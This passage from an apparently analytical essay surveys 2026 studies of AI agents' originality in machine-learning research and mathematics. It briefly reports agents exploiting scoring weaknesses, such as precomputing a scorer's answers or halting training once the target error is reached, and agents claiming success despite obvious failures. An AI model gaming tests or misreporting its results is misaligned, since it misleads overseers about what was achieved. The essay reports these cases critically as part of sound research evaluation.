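Li and colleagues note that none of these solutions contains a new technical building block. Each applies familiar parts in ways the usual approach to the task would not suggest, so they are recombinations on the scale of novelty set out earlier. Only Kimi's solution is a way of building a predictive model, and engineers have used estimates of motion to predict video frames since the 1980s. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, the Chinese company that makes LongCat, though the manual review gives some protection against favouritism.

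The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined known improvements. Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the test, five times as many as were novel. In one of these, an agent had to measure the differences between a million pairs of strings. It worked out how the scorer generated the pairs, calculated every answer before the timed part began, and then looked the answers up. Under Li's rules, such tricks never count as novel, which is sensible for judging research. But the agent did abandon the expected method for a strange one that scored well, which is evidence against the idea that agents can only follow convention.

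The figure of 1.2 per cent describes only the highest-scoring solutions. The researchers ran 756 attempts and judged the novelty of a third of them, so they would usually have missed an original idea that scored badly. They also did not judge any human work in the same way. Each of the 36 tasks came with an expert's solution, and judging those would have given a human figure for comparison. That figure would have been very rough, because experts who did something novel on one task in twenty would still have a 16 per cent chance of producing nothing novel in 36.

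### Novel attempts were no more effective

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) did include people. It used ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Many entrants publish their code and explanations as "notebooks", and each of the ten competitions had between 877 and 3,747 notebooks. Following a common definition in psychology, the researchers counted an idea as creative only if it was both novel and useful, and measured the two separately.

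They borrowed Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their inventor and ideas that are new in history. P-creativity, on a scale from 0 to 4, is how far an attempt departs from the agent's own earlier attempts. H-creativity, also from 0 to 4, is how far it departs from the notebooks that people published for the same competition. Usefulness is called impact:

Impact = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

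S is the attempt's score, S₀ is the score of the competition's sample entry, and S₁ is the top human score. An attempt with an impact of 0 is no better than the sample entry, and one with an impact of 1 matches the top human score.

To measure H-creativity, a program retrieved the notebooks most similar to the agent's attempt, and GPT-5 compared them. An aspect of the design counted as new only if it differed from every retrieved notebook. A score of 1 means a known strategy with a real but modest change, and 2 means a departure in one major respect, such as the model family. A score of 4 requires a different approach to the whole problem.

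GPT-5 had an average H-creativity of 1.42 when run in AIDE, a program that repeatedly extends the best attempt so far, compared with 0.74 for notebooks of gold-medal standard. The smaller Qwen3-32B scored about the same as those notebooks. But only 21 per cent of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough for any medal. From one GPT-5 attempt to the next, changes in novelty (P-creativity) had almost no correlation with changes in impact (−0.02).

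A method can differ from everyone else's because it is original or because it is irrelevant. To find the score that irrelevance alone would produce, Bhushan and colleagues judged solutions written for one competition against the notebooks of a different one. These mismatched solutions averaged 2.39, well above GPT-5's 1.42, so GPT-5's attempts were not simply random departures from the notebooks.

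The agents were poor at deciding when to drop an unusual idea. Ninety-two attempts ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for impact. In 87 per cent of these cases the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median gain in impact was zero. In one run on cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 arrived at a novel approach on its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. Agents even abandoned low-impact attempts less often than high-impact ones, at 6.5 per cent compared with 16.4 per cent.

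This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Yang's team that agents stay close to human designs. A score of 1.42 lies between a modest twist and one major departure, which is not far from a difference of one module. The more important difference between the studies is that Bhushan's team also scored people on the same scale, and the people scored lower. If we called the agents unoriginal on this evidence, we would have to call the gold-medal notebooks unoriginal too.

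That comparison probably overstates how original the agents are relative to humans. People wrote the medal-standard notebooks after each competition closed, when they could study the leading solutions and everything else the community had shared. The notebooks may therefore be a poor measure of the originality of those who first found the winning approaches. The scores also depend on GPT-5 as the judge. It agreed fairly well with human raters on P-creativity, and a check found no sign that it favoured its own work, but the human ratings did not cover H-creativity.

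### Does recombining mean that agents cannot invent?

All three groups set tasks that reward a high score, and recombining existing methods is a good way to get one. A person who needed the best possible bird classifier by tomorrow would also take a strong published method, adjust it and average several copies, because spending the day on an untested idea would be foolish. To learn whether an agent could invent something, we would have to observe it on a task where invention was the sensible approach.

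The limited computing budgets made it even less sensible for agents to try inventing methods. In the experiment by Yang's team, an agent had one day on one chip for up to ten solutions. Training the smaller version of the original transformer took four chip-days (half a day on eight chips), and training the larger one took 28. An agent with an equally good idea could not have tested it at that scale, and the work of Gundlach's team suggests that some ideas look ordinary until someone tests them at a large scale.

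The scoring may explain some of the agents' recombination, but probably not all of it, so changing the incentives may not be enough. Li and colleagues cite recent work in which original ideas stayed rare even when the search explicitly aimed for novelty and diversity. Similarly, in Smith's experiment with DNA patterns, prompts for a paradigm shift worked no better than a simple control.

Radical inventions are also rare among people. Suppose that one human method in 10,000 opens a new line of progress. Equally inventive agents would then have a 93 per cent chance of producing no such method in a sample of 700, about the number Yang's team collected. Finding none is therefore very weak evidence that agents are worse than people at radical invention. The samples are much better evidence about ordinary originality, such as how often an agent adds a useful new component.

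The low scores of the 23 methods outside the space are ambiguous too. The ideas may have been bad, or only undeveloped, since a first attempt at a new approach often loses to an old one that people have refined for years. Li's team describe a small example of an agent dropping an idea too early. While speeding up a cryptographic calculation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and gave it up. The researchers then restarted the agent from the same code with its notes and memory erased, and it returned to the abandoned algorithm, implemented it properly and overtook the original run.

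None of the three groups tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, and Bhushan's team used models from 2025. It is unclear whether better models are more original. GPT-5 had much higher H-creativity than Qwen3-32B, but none of the three novel solutions in Li's sample came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the models with the highest best-of-three scores. Three solutions are too few to show a trend.

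The sceptics have better evidence in how agents judge and pursue ideas. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that coding agents routinely presented well-established techniques as creative ones. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated the cosine learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps along a smooth curve, as a creative breakthrough, although developers have used it for years. An agent that cannot tell which ideas are new will struggle to look for new ones on purpose. The same agents began with varied ideas but narrowed their search until they were mostly trying out settings and building ensembles.

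Bhushan's team saw a similar narrowing in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. Early in a run, about 75 per cent of the relevant passages considered a fundamentally different approach, and by the end only about 25 per cent did. People in the same competitions also became less exploratory, but more gradually. Narrowing is reasonable after finding a good approach, but the agents narrowed just as readily around a bad one.

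Better software can counter some of this. Li's team let Claude Opus 4.8 redesign the software around LongCat-2.0. Among other things, Opus added a reminder after every five saved versions to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. On one task the agent responded by switching from Python to the faster language C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The reminder helped the agent make progress again, but rewriting a program in C is not a new idea.

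### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the originality of agents and people, researchers would give both the same tasks, reading material, computing budget and number of attempts. Judges would score the results without knowing which came from agents. The researchers would also have to develop unusual methods further before rejecting them.

Yang's team may already have the data to answer part of this question. They have the design of every human method in their collection, so they could measure how far each one is from the methods published before it. If about 70 per cent of human methods were also within one module of a predecessor, the agents' 73.7 per cent would be unremarkable. If the human figure were 20 per cent, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. The comparison would probably favour people somewhat, because a published paper normally has to claim something new,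 while an agent submits whatever it has when time runs out.

Another recent study compares agents with people more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to develop an idea for a training method that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small LLMs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same faults, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results.

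The researchers acknowledge that the conditions were far from equal. People could not test or revise their proposals, whereas the winning agent method was the best of about 150 that the agents tried and scored. The results also measure how well the ideas worked rather than how new they were. The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly, and agents that explored more widely did not do better. On tasks with a good scoring measure, an agent seems able to outperform one-shot human ideas without exploring especially widely.

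*IdeaTaste* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, though of research ideas rather than finished methods. It compares LLMs' proposals with papers that people wrote in 2026, and it scores those papers against one another to give a human baseline. In its blind review, 39 per cent of the judgements on human-written documents wrongly labelled them as AI-generated, so reviewers could not have reliably applied any bias about AI to the right documents. However, some of the LLMs are recent enough to have been trained on the human papers.

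Comparing proposals alone can be misleading, however, because a strange idea is easy to overrate before anyone has tried it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises an experiment with earlier models in which reviewers found an LLM's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the LLM's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

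A comparison should also let agents choose the problem, since deciding what to work on is a large part of originality. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, and AI reviewers rated their novelty low. Those reviewers had not been calibrated against human decisions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether papers by people would have scored higher. The kind of research also changed with the one or two sentences that set the general area, so it is hard to tell how much of the originality came from the agent and how much from its instructions.

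Even a fair comparison would mostly measure everyday originality, because a few hundred human methods would rarely include anything as important as the transformer. The cutoff test described earlier, in which an AI looks for a replacement for the LSTM, is better suited to radical inventions because the researchers would know that people had found a much better design.

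## Can AI agents carry out open-ended AI research?

Research means choosing a question, forming an idea that might answer it, running experiments and judging the results. In an automated search such as AlphaEvolve, people choose the question and a program judges the results, so the system only has to form and test ideas. Open-ended research has no such program. By autumn 2026, agents could run experiments for days with almost no help. But LLMs' ideas had disappointed when people carried them out, agents were slow to abandon failing projects, and people still chose nearly all the questions.

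### Ideas before and after someone tries them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 specialists in language technology to write one research idea each. All the ideas were about prompting, the craft of wording instructions to an LLM, because such projects need little computing power. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, but only about 5 per cent, or roughly 200, remained after a program removed near-duplicates, so an LLM may have far fewer distinct ideas than its output suggests.

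After all the proposals were rewritten in one style to hide which came from the LLM, 79 researchers reviewed them. They rated the LLM's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and perhaps slightly less feasible.

In the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, gave 43 researchers one idea each, at random, from topics they had said they preferred. Twenty-four got an LLM's idea and 19 got a human one. They spent 103 hours on average writing the code, running the experiments and producing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from:

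| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas after experiments | LLM ideas as proposals | LLM ideas after experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The LLM's ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did, and this erased the LLM's lead. Its ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance.

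Si and colleagues think that reviewers of the proposals often assumed a method would work. Reviewers who saw results asked whether the method beat a simple alternative, whether the comparison was fair and how much computing it needed. Six of the LLM's proposals called for experts or native speakers to rate a model's answers, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save money. This change explains little, because leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

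The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment does not change how new an idea is. Perhaps reviewers who saw the full method recognised more of it from earlier work.

These scores are weak evidence about what the systems of 2026 could invent, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and a prompting trick is very different from a new training method. But judging ideas before trying them is likely to remain difficult. Scores for proposals mostly correlated only weakly with scores for finished projects, and for the LLM's ideas the correlation on excitement was negative. A laboratory that asked an LLM for a thousand new paradigms therefore could not rely on experts to pick the best from the summaries, and would have to test many of them.

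### When people set the goal and the score

Agents do far better when someone has already defined success. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't measure a speedup of real training. The test also measures engineering, since the task is to make an existing procedure faster rather than to find a better way to learn.

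A project from April 2026 left more to the agents. They worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method closes:

share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80, a method that scores 75 closes three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

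The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did more than tune someone else's method. But people chose the problem and defined how results were scored, and the agents had perhaps ten times the working hours of the two researchers. Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers of August 2026 worked under similar conditions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set these agents to work on faults that people had already identified, such as deception and flattery, and the agents could score every method they tried. Both projects are good evidence that agents can form useful ideas when they can quickly test which ones work, but a search for a new paradigm would rarely have such a test.

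### Writing a whole paper

Several groups have asked agents to do everything from the idea to the finished paper. The best-known system is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. It proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. In 2025, the team submitted three papers from its second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That paper reported that a training method failed to help networks combine familiar concepts. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

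Acceptance is also a noisy measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. And because AI-generated papers cost little to produce, a developer can submit many and announce only the successes.

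In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra describe four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with a pipeline of six LLM agents, one for each stage of research. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

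Trehan and Chopra found that agents lost track of earlier decisions, claimed success despite obvious failures, lacked specialist knowledge and designed weak experiments. Two other faults matter more for inventing new techniques. The agents fell back on tools and methods common in their training data, and they drifted towards something simpler than the plan when implementation became difficult. An agent with an unusual idea might therefore test an ordinary one instead and record the unusual one as a failure.

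### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, so that no model could have read the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for LLM use, and additional credits for experiments. For each question, one of the original authors reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

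The first question was whether researchers can describe an LLM's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's parameters. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute gave several reasons for rejecting the agent's answer:

- The agent had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without any principle behind the choice, and its results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten.
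- It trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which is close to circular.
- Its training sets were small, and it gave little justification for them.
- In a fair comparison, changing parameters controlled the model no better than an existing method that adjusts the network's internal activity, so it was unclear what the work was for.
- The writing was so dense and so full of qualifications that he struggled to tell what the agent had done.

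Africa still gave the paper three out of four for originality. He also thought one finding was significant: a model can take on the style of a misaligned model without giving harmful answers.

The second question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. These models can become inaccurate without warning when the data change. The agent had to use something special about this kind of model to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the changes are harmless. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

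The agent then proposed an alarm that uses only the model's outputs. Nguyen found that it closely matched methods other researchers had already published. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones. The comparison with a rival method was also open to doubt, because the agent had written its own version of that method even though the original code was public. Nguyen did praise the paper's honest account of its limitations.

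The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, fixed rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the agent software, which the researchers had to fix. Before the trial, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled those the human teams had started with.

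Both agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personalities had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a direction after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and tried nothing fundamentally different in the remaining days. Both tested their most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the result was poor. This practice would be especially harmful to ideas whose benefit appears only at scale.

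A reviewing agent read successive drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their LLM budget unspent.

Kirgis's team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the failure. This agent found a better dataset, with real changes, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate at scale.

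Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the same questions. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. The agents also had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. The largest gap is the lack of a human comparison. The original teams worked for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection.

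Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of a first conclusion. The cause matters for the ceiling argument. Developers could plausibly train an agent to run larger tests before giving up on an idea, and to start again when reviews stay bad, but they have no obvious way to train it to think of a seventh approach after six have failed.

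### Can Claude choose a better next step than a researcher?

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. Its staff looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each one what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

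The choice of cases favoured the models, because every comparison set an untried suggestion against a human decision that had already turned out badly. The experiments by Si's team showed how good an untried suggestion can look. Anthropic acknowledges that its test is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgement. When it ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

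The two figures allow a rough calculation. If all research decisions were of one kind or the other, and a share q of them were detours, Claude's suggestion would win

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all comparisons. This exceeds one-half only if q is more than about 68 per cent, and researchers presumably do not go wrong that often. So the 64 per cent figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. An adviser that is often right when a researcher is about to go wrong would still be valuable, provided that the researcher could tell when to listen.

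The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, because the models faced the same cases. But the 129 decisions were about what to check or try next within an existing investigation. Skill at these would make research faster. Deciding to abandon recurrent networks, or to spend a year on an approach that most colleagues think is hopeless, takes a different sort of judgement, and nobody has a comparable set of cases for testing it.

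Using LLMs to judge whole projects has a similar weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLM reviewers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A reliable AI judge of research would be very valuable because developers could use its verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The reviewing agent in Kirgis's experiment kept rejecting bad papers, but that doesn't show it was reliable, because it never saw a good paper and might have rejected anything.

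### What a 1 per cent speedup costs

An AI agent with modest research ability can still be useful if its work is cheap and keeps producing gains. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, compared the cost of progress by people and by agents in the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

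METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only on smaller budgets. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an LLM estimate the effort behind each record. It arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure excludes the cost of chips, on which the contributors had spent little, and the work behind any published ideas they borrowed.

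METR then gave six LLMs the 78th record, from March 2026, and up to about $10,000 each for the LLM and its experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. If each spent the full $10,000, every 1 per cent cost about $6,700 with Opus 4.8 and $10,000 with GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 for people. The agents were still good value at small budgets because their early gains cost less than their later ones.

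The horizons depend heavily on the uncertain estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. A more efficient setup would produce the same gains for less money, but METR doubts it would increase them much.

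Even if an agent is good value for the first $1,000, hiring a second one may not produce the same gain again. METR explains why by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches works quickly until they are bare, and a second agent of the same height then finds nothing to pick. A person with a ladder is slower but can keep going. On this model, agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and spending more money or running more copies won't help them find others. METR doesn't intend the model to be taken literally, but the agents' progress did flatten in roughly this way.

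The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and thought about 70 per cent were good enough to adopt. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by timing each training step. But the maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. A few of the changes exploited the contest, for example by ending training as soon as the error reached the target.

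People have done more than tune settings in the same contest. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. The third record introduced the optimiser Muon, which developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A record from late in the contest introduced a new form of attention. Four records list an AI agent as a co-contributor, and all four used ideas of shallow or moderate depth that the agents imported or adapted. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because four randomly chosen recent human records might look similar.

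The contest also rewards borrowing existing ideas. By the LLM's estimates, an original idea took roughly eight times as many hours per 1 per cent speedup as an imported one. Muon's greatest benefit came outside the speedrun, in models thousands of times larger, and a score for small-scale training time could not have measured that benefit. An agent that maximises the score per dollar would therefore have good reason to avoid work that might lead to another technique as useful as Muon.

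These results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a related contest limited to the optimiser, and its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks Fable 5 first and Opus 5 second, both well ahead of Opus 4.8. Newer agents can probably find harder improvements, but the scores don't show whether their gains came from deeper ideas or more thorough tuning.

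### How the laboratories measure automation

In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and it said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to reach the more demanding goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

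An intern of this kind would speed up research but might not change its direction. A system could meet the definition by completing well-defined tasks and still fail at open-ended questions, as Kirgis's agents did.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's autonomy scale at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The rise is so steep that it almost certainly reflects some real change. But Claude could lead a quarter of the work by taking over routine projects, and its share could keep rising while people still make every decision about which approaches to pursue.

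Anthropic says that people are still better than AI at deciding what to work on, which findings to believe and when to give up on an approach. It says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce that ability. If they cannot, it suggests, progress might depend on a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. This is very close to the ceiling scenario, and Anthropic raises it despite having a strong commercial interest in its being false.

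Anthropic thinks this outcome unlikely. It argues that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The change from 51 to 64 per cent fits that view, but it is a short trend in a narrow skill. Anthropic also argues that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work. This argument supports faster progress within the current paradigm, but it doesn't show whether people or AI would find the next one.

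Agents might help people find a new paradigm. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* imagines a laboratory in which 800 researchers look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new ones. It says models often "fall down altogether" at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas. But both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, so agents would speed up both. A researcher with a strange idea could have agents build and test dozens of versions of it, including some that nobody would otherwise have had time to try. The 200 would still have to compete with the 800 for chips, and managers would have to decide how many to give to ideas that have not yet worked.

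## Do AI discoveries in mathematics show that models can go beyond known methods?

A mathematician can test a strange idea by trying to write a proof, whereas an AI researcher needs chips to test one. In 2026, LLM-based systems wrote proofs that settled problems people had failed to solve for decades. Mathematics is therefore the best evidence that such systems can find what no person has found, though it is harder to tell whether they used new ideas.

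Many of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved matches the problem they meant, but they do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Earlier claims lacked this safeguard. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the person maintaining the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

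### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting for the benchmark described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He chose only problems whose solution would be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had found it. The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean.

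Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. Five models got one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. Astra disproved one statement with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five solved problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. Epoch also ran Astra on most of the remaining problems, usually two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

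These scores may understate the models' ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. But Erdős problems cover only part of mathematics.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through a large release by OpenAI. The list counts solutions from anyone, with any budget, so a model would not necessarily score 25 per cent now under Epoch's rules. The models Epoch tested had no training data from after June, so they could not have memorised the answers.

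### What have outsiders confirmed?

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can include several proofs of the same result, so the 722 manuscripts do not represent 722 separate discoveries. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

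Many of the results have Lean proofs, but according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

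OpenAI's best-known claim came a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. Under the equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and the official problem allows such a force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

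Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they differ (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). In one step, the written proof controls a function's behaviour with four extra derivatives (measures of how quickly it changes), while the Lean version needs five. For another estimate, the Lean version uses a substantially different argument.

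Bastounis and his colleagues object that a Lean proof can confirm a theorem without confirming the paper that goes with it, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore much better established than OpenAI's explanation of it.

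On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved a breakdown with no outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

That day, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. It says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, specialists certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. They used several independent checking programs, so a bug in one was unlikely to let a false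 proof through.

This result superseded one of OpenAI's October claims, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it holds.

### New ideas or known tools?

The Erdős problem that an OpenAI model settled in May, the unit distance problem, is to find how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs cannot grow much faster than the number of points. The model disproved this using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, as Quanta Magazine reported. Within days, people used related techniques to solve other important problems.

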